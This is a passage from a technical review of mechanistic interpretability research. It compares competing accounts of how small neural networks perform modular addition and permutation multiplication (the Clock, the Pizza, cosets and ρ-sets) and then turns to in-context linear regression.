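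Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used the trained search that Geiger and colleagues developed to find 22 directions in Gemma4-12B whose values control the answer to a sum or subtraction. They did not choose a shape in advance. Swapping these values between two problems produced the other problem's full answer in 69% to 86% of cases. The 11 most wave-like directions alone recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference may arise because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama has a single token for each number up to 999.

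The same study shows a limit of comparing distances, which gives the same score whether two encodings use the same directions or rotated ones. When Juan and colleagues used the directions they had found for text problems on problems shown as images, or the reverse, they recovered 53% of the effect. After a rotation and a change of scale, they recovered 91%.

They also separated the directions that determine Gemma's next digit from 13 other directions that have almost no effect on it. For pairs of numbers with the same first digit, swapping only those 13 kept the first digit the same and changed the second to match the other number 78% of the time. Gemma therefore holds information about later digits before it writes the first. It could store each digit separately, or store the whole number and extract the digits as it needs them.

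## Addition modulo n: the Clock, the Pizza and the Chinese remainder theorem

Circles like those in language models' number representations also appear in small networks that learn only addition modulo n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 3 + 11 = 2, because the count restarts from 0 at 12. A network trained on this task receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and gives a logit to each candidate answer c. Researchers can examine the network's behaviour on all n² possible inputs, but they have still described its computation in several ways, and they disagree about whether the descriptions are of different algorithms.

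### Waves

Such a network usually starts by looking up an embedding for each number. If we read off one coordinate of the embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on, we get a list of n values v₀, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list, and two sums measure how much of it the list contains:

C_k = Σⱼ vⱼ cos(2πkj/n),  S_k = Σⱼ vⱼ sin(2πkj/n)

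The strength of frequency k is √(C_k² + S_k²). The list (1, 0, −1, 0) contains only frequency 1, while (1, 0, 0, 0) has the same strength at every frequency. The transform loses no information, so every network can be described in terms of waves, but the description is informative only when a few frequencies account for most of the strength.

How many frequencies a network appears to use can depend on the order in which the researcher lists the numbers. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) studied a transformer that had learned multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that networks use all frequencies for this task. Nguyen sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so their logarithms to base 2 are 2 and 3. These add up to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, and 4 × 3 is 2¹ = 2 modulo 5.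 In the usual order, none of the network's 512 hidden neurons had more than 85% of its Fourier energy (squared strength) at one frequency. In the new order, 496 did, and four frequencies stood out in the embeddings.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorised these pairs quickly but took about 10,000 passes through the data to answer nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that it adds angles, and later researchers called this algorithm the Clock. Here is how the Clock computes 3 + 11 modulo 12, where each step round the circle is 30°.

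1. It places both numbers on a circle. The number 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1), and 11 is at 330°, with coordinates (0.866, −0.5).
2. It multiplies coordinates to find the point at the sum of the two angles. The cosine is 0 × 0.866 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and the sine is 1 × 0.866 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. This is the point at 60°.
3. It compares this point with the position of each candidate c. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for c = 2, 0.866 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

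In general, with w = 2πk/n, the score for c is cos(w(a + b − c)). On a single circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the answer itself. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds their scores. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network used five frequencies. A sum of the five cosines, with only their five weights fitted, explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence that the network computes with these frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it gets from the two separate angles to their sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points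 out that the analysis did not explain how the MLP produces the required values, and describes that step as numerical integration.

### The Pizza

The second step of the Clock needs multiplication. A transformer's attention can multiply, because it computes weights from the input and applies them to other parts of the input. To see what happens without this ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The second can only add the two embeddings before passing them to the MLP.

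They named the second network's algorithm the Pizza. It starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two embeddings. For 3 and 11 modulo 12, the midpoint is (0.433, 0.25), which lies at 30°, half the 60° that the Clock finds. Other pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though sometimes on the opposite side. Each sum has its own line, and the region closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

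The network then has to identify the line without caring which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do this, and an MLP can compute them easily, since |x| is the sum of what a ReLU gives for x and for −x. For a midpoint (x, y), Zhong and colleagues give this simple version:

α = |x| − |y|,  β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

These formulas roughly double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here α = 0.183 and β = 0.354, which is a point at about 63°. The score α cos(wc) + β sin(wc) is 0.398 for c = 2 and 0.354 for the runner-up, c = 3, so the answer is correct. The circuit in the trained network is more complicated, but its scores follow the same pattern:

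score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on a − b. The second is the Clock's score.

| a and b (sum 2 modulo 12) | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

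The Pizza fails on 4 and 10 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, and a network can combine circles so that pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The two gradients must be the same in a network that adds the embeddings first, but in one that multiplies them, the effect of changing a depends on b.

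Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza, the difference determines the logit, so distance irrelevance is 0.

They also deleted all but a few circles from the embeddings to see which answers the network still got right.

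| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

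For the constant-attention network, they also fitted both formulas to the logits from each single circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. Without the Pizza result for comparison, the 75% could have been mistaken for evidence of a Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either formula explains 81% of the variance in the other's logits. This is because the extra factor, |cos|, has an average of 0.64 and an average square of 0.5, and 0.64²/0.5 is about 0.81. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock formula is therefore higher than it would have been for a pure Pizza, although they had no rival formula in mind when they measured it.

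To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with a mixture of ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change required a larger share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width increases the capacity of the linear layers more than that of attention.

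This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form circles. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the algorithms of the other networks, whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, for later work.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both kinds of network follow a single, more general algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a common factor, then a number's remainders after division by each of them determine that number modulo n.

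For example, since 91 = 7 × 13, we can add 40 and 61 modulo 91 using only their remainders modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7, both numbers are 5, and 5 + 5 = 3. Modulo 13, they are 1 and 9, and 1 + 9 = 10. The numbers below 91 that leave remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Of these, only 10 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, so the answer is 10.

A coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder, and the method finds the one number that lies in all the required cosets. A wave can mark out cosets. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 sit at the same point on its circle. But 67 is prime, so there are no such cosets modulo 67, and a wave of frequency 11 puts 0, 6, 12 and 18 at four nearby points, each 5.4° from the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset.

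In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the output layer picks the number that lies in all of them. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough modulo 113 to give a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score, and 13 are enough modulo one million. The number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks also grew logarithmically with n.

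The account rests on a model of what single neurons compute. Before its ReLU, a "simple neuron" has the value

N(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′)

where f is its frequency and φ and φ′ shift the two waves. This fitted nearly all first-layer neurons in every architecture they tried, and in most training settings they could replace the neurons with the formula without losing accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

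They prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets. This cannot help to choose between algorithms because, as they say, every wave satisfies it. The numbers for which a wave is positive are always neighbours on its circle, in both the Clock and the Pizza. A more informative result is that networks trained modulo 66 disproportionately learned frequencies that give exact cosets. The remainder theorem suggests such a bias, but neither the Clock nor the Pizza gives any reason to expect it.

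### Discs, circles and doughnuts

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and denied that the two attention types produce different circuits. For each pair (a, b), they treated the values of all the neurons of one frequency as the coordinates of a point. The n² points form a shape, which they classified by its Betti numbers. These count its separate pieces (β₀), loops (β₁) and enclosed hollow spaces (β₂).

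| Shape | β₀, β₁, β₂ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1, 0, 0 | The network has added the two embeddings, as in the Pizza |
| Circle | 1, 1, 0 | The network has found the angle of a + b, as in the Clock |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | 1, 2, 1 | The network still holds a and b separately |

The formula for a simple neuron limits the possible shapes. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, all their values are weighted sums of two numbers, cos(2πfa/n) + cos(2πfb/n) and the same expression with sines. These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the shape is a disc. If the shifts differ, the values depend on the sine and cosine of each angle separately, which gives a torus. Simple neurons therefore can't produce the Clock's circle before the ReLU.

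Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59: the two transformers, an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, and an MLP that receives them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, and they compared the distributions of these pairs across network types using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The two transformers differed from each other by only 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side MLP by at least 0.17. In a separate set of networks with up to three layers, the first layer usually formed a disc in both transformers and a torus in the side-by-side MLP, with circles appearing in later layers.

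They concluded that all these networks implement the same map, from a torus to a circle, in different ways. But that map is modular addition described geometrically. The pairs (a, b) form the torus and the sums form the circle, so any correct network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with a circle implements it.

### One algorithm or two?

The Clock and the Pizza are different procedures. The Clock's intermediate point depends only on a + b, while the Pizza's also depends on a − b. Neither point can be worked out from the other. For example, on a 12-hour face, 4 and 10 have the same midpoint as 5 and 11, but their sums modulo 12 are 2 and 4.

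It is less clear that trained networks divide into the same two classes. The disc in the released network is good evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, in which attention completes the multiplication. But it is not evidence against the original account by Nanda and colleagues, in which attention and the MLP do the multiplication together. They looked for the angle of a + b in the MLP's output, and a network could form a disc before the ReLU and still have that angle afterwards.

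The two transformers also differ in a way that the shapes do not capture. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the earlier measures to their own networks, gradient symmetricity still separated the two transformers well, with a discrepancy of 0.775, but distance irrelevance separated them much less, at 0.208. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also responded directly to a + b, so attention was doing a little multiplication.

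Betti numbers miss this partly because they don't measure size. At the output, a Pizza places each pair at the angle of a + b and at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b. Modulo 59, this distance ranges from 0.03 to 1, so the points form a broad ring with a tiny hole. An ideal Clock gives a thin ring with a large hole. Both rings have Betti numbers 1, 1, 0, although the size of the hole is what distinguishes the two formulas. The hole can also be too small for the software to detect, which is how Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the discs they sometimes found at the output.

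Distance irrelevance has the opposite weakness: it exaggerates how well a network fits the Clock. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so the measure would be zero divided by zero. A high value in a real network shows only that the remaining variation depends little on a − b. Sager and colleagues obtained values of 0.976 to 0.990 from MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side and have neither embeddings nor attention, while the original Clock network scored 0.85. The sharp boundary between the algorithms is also partly a result of the cut-offs Zhong and colleagues chose, 98% for symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention had a wide range of values on both measures.

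The approximate remainder theorem describes how a network combines several frequencies, while the Clock and the Pizza describe what happens within one, so a network could follow the theorem using either algorithm. McCracken and colleagues similarly attribute earlier disagreements to researchers working at different levels of abstraction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes the combination step, as a majority vote among waves.

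Descriptions can also differ at a lower level, in the shape of the weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that the input weights of MLPs trained modulo 97 are closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to the smooth waves that all these accounts assume. Replacing the input weights with ideal waves of either shape kept accuracy above 99.9%, provided the output weights stayed smooth. Few people would call a square-wave Clock a new algorithm, but there is no agreed rule for deciding this. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation between programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", and *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the matter "really a subjective decision".

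How much of the multiplication that attention performs and how strongly the correct logit depends on a − b are objective facts about a network. In networks with ordinary attention, attention seems to perform a little of the multiplication, and the strength of the logit's dependence on a − b varies from one trained network to the next.

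## Multiplying permutations: matrix representations or cosets

Researchers who disagree about modular addition have often studied different kinds of network. Two teams who studied how networks multiply permutations used the same architecture, task and training setup but reported different algorithms.

A permutation of the numbers 1 to 5 sends each number to one of the same five, with no two going to the same one. The product ab means "apply b, then a", and the order matters. For example, with three numbers, let a swap 1 and 2, and let b swap 2 and 3. Then ab sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while ba sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

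The 120 permutations of five numbers form a group called S₅, which means that the product of any two is also in S₅ and every permutation a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. The numbers 0 to n − 1 form another group under addition modulo n.

Both teams trained networks with one hidden layer that take a and b and output a logit for each of the 120 candidates c for the product. Each hidden neuron outputs ReLU(L(a) + R(b)), where the number L(a) depends only on a and the number R(b) depends only on b. The logits are weighted sums of these outputs.

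### The matrix account

We can write a permutation as a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row j of column i if it sends i to j. Multiplying the matrices for a and b then gives the matrix for ab. For the swaps above:

```
0 1 0     1 0 0     0 0 1
1 0 0  ×  0 0 1  =  1 0 0
0 0 1     0 1 0     0 1 0
```

In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The 5-by-5 matrices for S₅ all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the "standard" representation, which has 4-by-4 matrices and is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller representations. Another irreducible representation is the sign, a 1-by-1 matrix that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for those made of an odd number.

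Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

With the 5-by-5 matrices, this trace is how many of the five numbers ab and c send to the same place. It is 5 for the correct answer and at most 3 for any other, since two permutations that agree on four numbers must agree on the fifth. The standard representation gives the same scores minus 1. If ρ(a) is a rotation matrix instead, the three steps become the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

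Their main evidence came from one network trained on S₅. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. L and R could have varied in 120 dimensions, but almost all their variance lay in the 17 dimensions spanned by the entries of these two representations. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) in the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss.

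Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This low error is weaker evidence than it seems, because they first projected the activations onto functions built from the entries of ρ(ab). After that projection, a change of coordinates returns the exact entries as long as all 16 are present. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variance lay in the span of those functions, while 76.7% depended on a or b alone.

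### The sign neuron

A subgroup is a group inside a larger one, such as the 60 even permutations in S₅. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. The even permutations have two cosets, themselves and the odd permutations. The cosets in modular addition are a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the network's neurons detect which cosets the product belongs to and its output layer finds the permutation that fits, without multiplying matrices. Their simplest example is a neuron with L(a) = sgn(a) and R(b) = −sgn(b), where sgn is the sign of a permutation.

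| a | b | L(a) + R(b) | Neuron's output | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −2 | 0 | odd |

An output of 2 guarantees that the product is odd, but an output of 0 leaves the question open. A second neuron with both signs reversed outputs 2 only in the last row. Together they give

|sgn(a) − sgn(b)| = 1 − sgn(a)·sgn(b)

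which is 0 for an even product and 2 for an odd one. The left side compares two coset labels, and the right side contains the product of two 1-by-1 matrices. Here the two accounts coincide, because the sign is both a representation and a label for the coset, so no experiment could tell them apart. The calculation is also the XOR of the four-point square, with odd as 1 and even as 0.

Chughtai and colleagues had found seven neurons of the same kind in their network. Four of them, two with positive and two with negative weights, are enough to compute a multiple of sgn(a)·sgn(b). But this sign only narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 60.

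### Neurons for other cosets

The even permutations are special because the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. The other subgroups that the networks use require combining different kinds of coset for a and b. For example, the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place form one of these subgroups. Multiplying them on one side by a fixed permutation gives all the permutations that send 5 to a particular number, and multiplying on the other side gives all those that send a particular number to 5.

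Suppose a neuron has to test whether ab sends 5 to 1. Since b acts first, it sends 5 to some number k, and ab sends 5 to 1 only if a sends that same k to 1. Stander and colleagues give an example with these values:

| k | L(a) if a sends k to 1 | R(b) if b sends 5 to k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the two values of k match. As with the sign neuron, a positive output rules out one possibility (that ab sends 5 to 1), and a second neuron with reversed signs gives a positive output when the sum is negative. Twenty-five such tests, one for each start and destination, identify any permutation in S₅.

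To find out whether real neurons behave like this, Stander and colleagues measured how much a function f varies within the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within one coset) / Var(f), summed over the cosets of H

The measure is 0 if f is constant on every coset. Because it adds the variances instead of averaging them, a function unrelated to a subgroup with six cosets would score about 6. Searching through the 156 subgroups of S₅ therefore does not produce low scores by chance. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for their best subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Deleting every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

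### Why the two readings diverged

Stander and colleagues did not dispute most of the earlier measurements. They had also noticed the concentration on a few representations, and thought of cosets only after plotting the neurons' values before the ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues had published a plot in which the embeddings cluster by the cosets of a 12-element subgroup, but were unsure whether the clustering meant anything.

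The neuron in the table shows why both patterns appear. R(b) is a weighted sum of the entries in the fifth column of b's permutation matrix, with weights −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Because the weights add up to zero, R(b) is also a weighted sum of entries of the standard representation. A researcher will therefore find the standard representation by projecting this neuron onto representations, but will also find that its values are constant on each of five cosets after sorting them by coset.

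The traces do not show which account is right either. The permutations ab and c share one coset of the form "sends i to j" for each starting number that they send to the same place, so a network that counted shared cosets would produce the traces that the matrix account predicts. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link.

Stander and colleagues also gave reasons for preferring cosets. Apart from the permutation's sign, they found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups had a correlation of about zero. S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so subgroups and representations cannot match one to one. In some cases, neurons for the same kind of subgroup concentrated on different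 representations in different training runs, although they did the same job. But they could not explain why each neuron concentrates on a single representation, when a function that is constant on cosets can usually contain several.

### Interventions that did not discriminate

Stander and colleagues used causal experiments to confirm their account. For example, they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which turns one neuron into a complete test for a coset, and the loss fell. They considered this result hard to explain with matrix representations.

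In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot be using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
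| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both. Wu and colleagues explain the lower loss without cosets. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x terms cancel in the sum over neurons, so switching to |x| roughly doubles the useful signal. A defender of cosets could answer that addition modulo a prime uses the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe. Even so, the tests cannot show that the S₅ networks work because of exact cosets.

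### A third account: ρ-sets

Wu and colleagues also proposed their own account, based on sets of vectors that a representation permutes, which they call ρ-sets. The standard representation of S₃ consists of rotations and reflections of a plane, and it permutes the three corners of an equilateral triangle. The standard representation of S₄ permutes the corners of a tetrahedron, and that of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

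Each neuron in their circuit uses two vectors u and v from the ρ-set and a vector w that all the neurons share. It has L(a) = uᵀρ(a)w and R(b) = −wᵀρ(b)v, and its output weight for candidate c is −uᵀρ(c)v. The circuit includes every pair (u, v):

score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU[uᵀρ(a)w − wᵀρ(b)v]

Since ρ(a) and ρ(b) only shuffle the vectors, we can relabel the terms of the sum to get

score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU[wᵀ(u − v)]

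The score now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. The gap between the correct answer's score and the highest other score is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs. Wu and colleagues proved that, for the standard representation, no other candidate can score higher than the correct answer.

The neuron that tests whether ab sends 5 to 1 has this form. Its u and v are the vectors for 1 and 5, and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the products of w with the five vectors. More generally, a neuron's L or R fits the ρ-set description exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation. Both teams described single neurons correctly but did not work out how the neurons combine.

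The ρ-set circuit's prediction differs from the trace algorithm's. In the sum for the standard representation, a candidate loses points for each number it sends to the wrong place, in proportion to the gap between two of the five values. For example, a candidate that gets three of the five numbers right loses 2 points if it mixes up k = 1 and k = 2, but 8 if it mixes up k = 1 and k = 5. The trace is the same in both cases. Unequal penalties like these may be one reason why traces left 15% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

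Wu and colleagues also explained why networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size. In the earlier work, Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices most often, which doesn't account for this difference. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs 10 vectors, and its full circuit takes up 100 of the 128 available neurons.

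### Short proofs as a test

Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to compare explanations. A researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a record of the verifier's steps proves the bound. A faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

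Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, but takes time proportional to m|G|³, where m is the number of hidden neurons and |G| the size of the group. An explanation is useful if it leads to a good bound in less time. The verifiers that Wu and colleagues wrote take time proportional to m|G|² and work as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
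2. Find a lower bound on the margin by which its correct logit beats every other.
3. Find an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference.

For ρ-sets, the second step needs only one run of the idealised network, because every pair has the same margin. The verifier uses the worst case for anything the explanation does not specify.

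| Method, 100 networks trained on S₅ | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average for ρ-sets combines bounds near 100% for about half the networks with bounds of 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that their account did not hold in 45 of the 100 networks, either because w differed between neurons or because some pairs (u, v) were missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. For the group A₅ of even permutations, the account did not hold in 78% of networks.

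The coset account gave no useful bound for any network. It requires L(a) + R(b) to be zero when the product is in the coset, but does not specify how far from zero the sum must be otherwise. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias (a constant added to each logit), which was large in practice. Training networks without a bias did not help. Wu and colleagues reported no separate bound for the matrix account, which they criticised for treating the ReLU step as a black box.

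### Is proof length a neutral judge?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for comparing interpretability methods, presents compact proofs as a way to score both accuracy and simplicity, with a proof's computational efficiency as the measure of its simplicity. The method is neutral in one respect, since no explanation can yield a bound higher than the network's true accuracy. Researchers who used it also found gaps in the account they favoured, whereas the causal experiments had not exposed gaps in the coset account.

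But someone has to turn an informal explanation into a verifier, and a low bound may reflect a poor translation. Researchers proposing a rival account wrote the coset verifier, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They regard a good bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a bad one as only weak evidence against it. The measured time also excludes the time spent finding the explanation. For ρ-sets, the search included an unreliable clustering step, which they ran several times for each network and kept the result with the best bound.

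We cannot use proof length to choose between two vocabularies for the same circuit. For the standard representation of S₅, we can state the whole ρ-set circuit in terms of cosets: each of the 25 tests has a neuron, all the neurons use the same five values, and the output weights lower the score of every candidate that disagrees with the test. With the exact weights filled in, this description would support the same proof in the same time. The coset account scored 0% because it was incomplete, not because it used cosets. The comparison is good evidence that the networks have the extra structure Wu and colleagues found, but not that matrices are a truer description of it.

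Preferring short proofs also favours symmetric explanations. The ρ-set verifier is fast because one margin covers every input. But a network could follow a less regular algorithm that takes nearly as long to check as the network takes to run, and a correct description of that algorithm would score badly.

### Later work

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why neurons settle on single representations, which the coset account could not explain. He, Wang and colleagues analysed networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair. They proved that, from a random start, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), and that its coefficients reduce to the form uᵀρ(a)w. However, the theorem does not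 require u to belong to a ρ-set, so it does not explain why neurons in the ReLU networks are constant on cosets.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some elements have no inverse. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) observes that in this line of research the solution was already well known, and interpretability supplied evidence that the network had learned it. The mathematics was well known, but Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their algorithm.

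The LessWrong post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* compares the two explanations directly, using transformers trained on two groups of 104 elements whose representations have identical traces but whose subgroups differ. Linear probes could often read the product's coset perfectly, but they did no better than a reference built only from the representations the network used most. The post concludes that cosets add nothing beyond the representations.

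Either account predicts this result, since a network that detects cosets also concentrates on the representations from which one can compute them. The probes also covered only "normal" subgroups, for which the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. The two groups differ mostly in their other subgroups. One has 53 subgroups of two elements, while the other has one. Apart from the sign neurons, the circuits that Stander and colleagues described in S₅ also use subgroups that are not normal.

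## Algorithms with the same answer, told apart by their intermediate steps

Researchers disagreed about whether matrices or cosets better explain the permutation networks. Those networks have one hidden layer, so researchers had only one set of intermediate values to compare. A network with many layers offers more evidence, because two algorithms with the same answer may approach it at different speeds or work out different parts of it first. Researchers have looked for such differences in networks that fit a linear rule to examples and in networks that track a long series of permutations.

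### Linear regression in a prompt

Language models can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Researchers study this in a simple setting by training transformers on prompts that list inputs x₁, x₂, … with their labels y₁, y₂, …, followed by a new input. Each label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, y = w·x, and the hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt.

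The standard solution, least squares, uses two summaries of the examples: the matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and the vector v = Σ yᵢxᵢ. The best weights are w = S⁻¹v. Suppose the prompt contains x = (2, 0) with label 2 and x = (0, 1) with label 1. Then S has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, v is (4, 1), and the weights are (1, 1).

If the labels are noisy, ridge regression usually predicts better. It adds a constant λ to the diagonal of S, which pulls the weights towards zero. With λ = 1, the example gives (0.8, 0.5). If the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the Bayesian posterior mean has the same formula with λ = σ²/τ². Ridge regression and the Bayesian posterior mean are then the same calculation, so no experiment on a network could favour one description over the other.

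Gradient descent and Newton's method reach the least-squares solution by different steps. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and repeatedly moves them downhill, with a step size η:

w ← w − η(Sw − v)

The iterative version of Newton's method improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, and uses w = Mv:

M ← 2M − MSM

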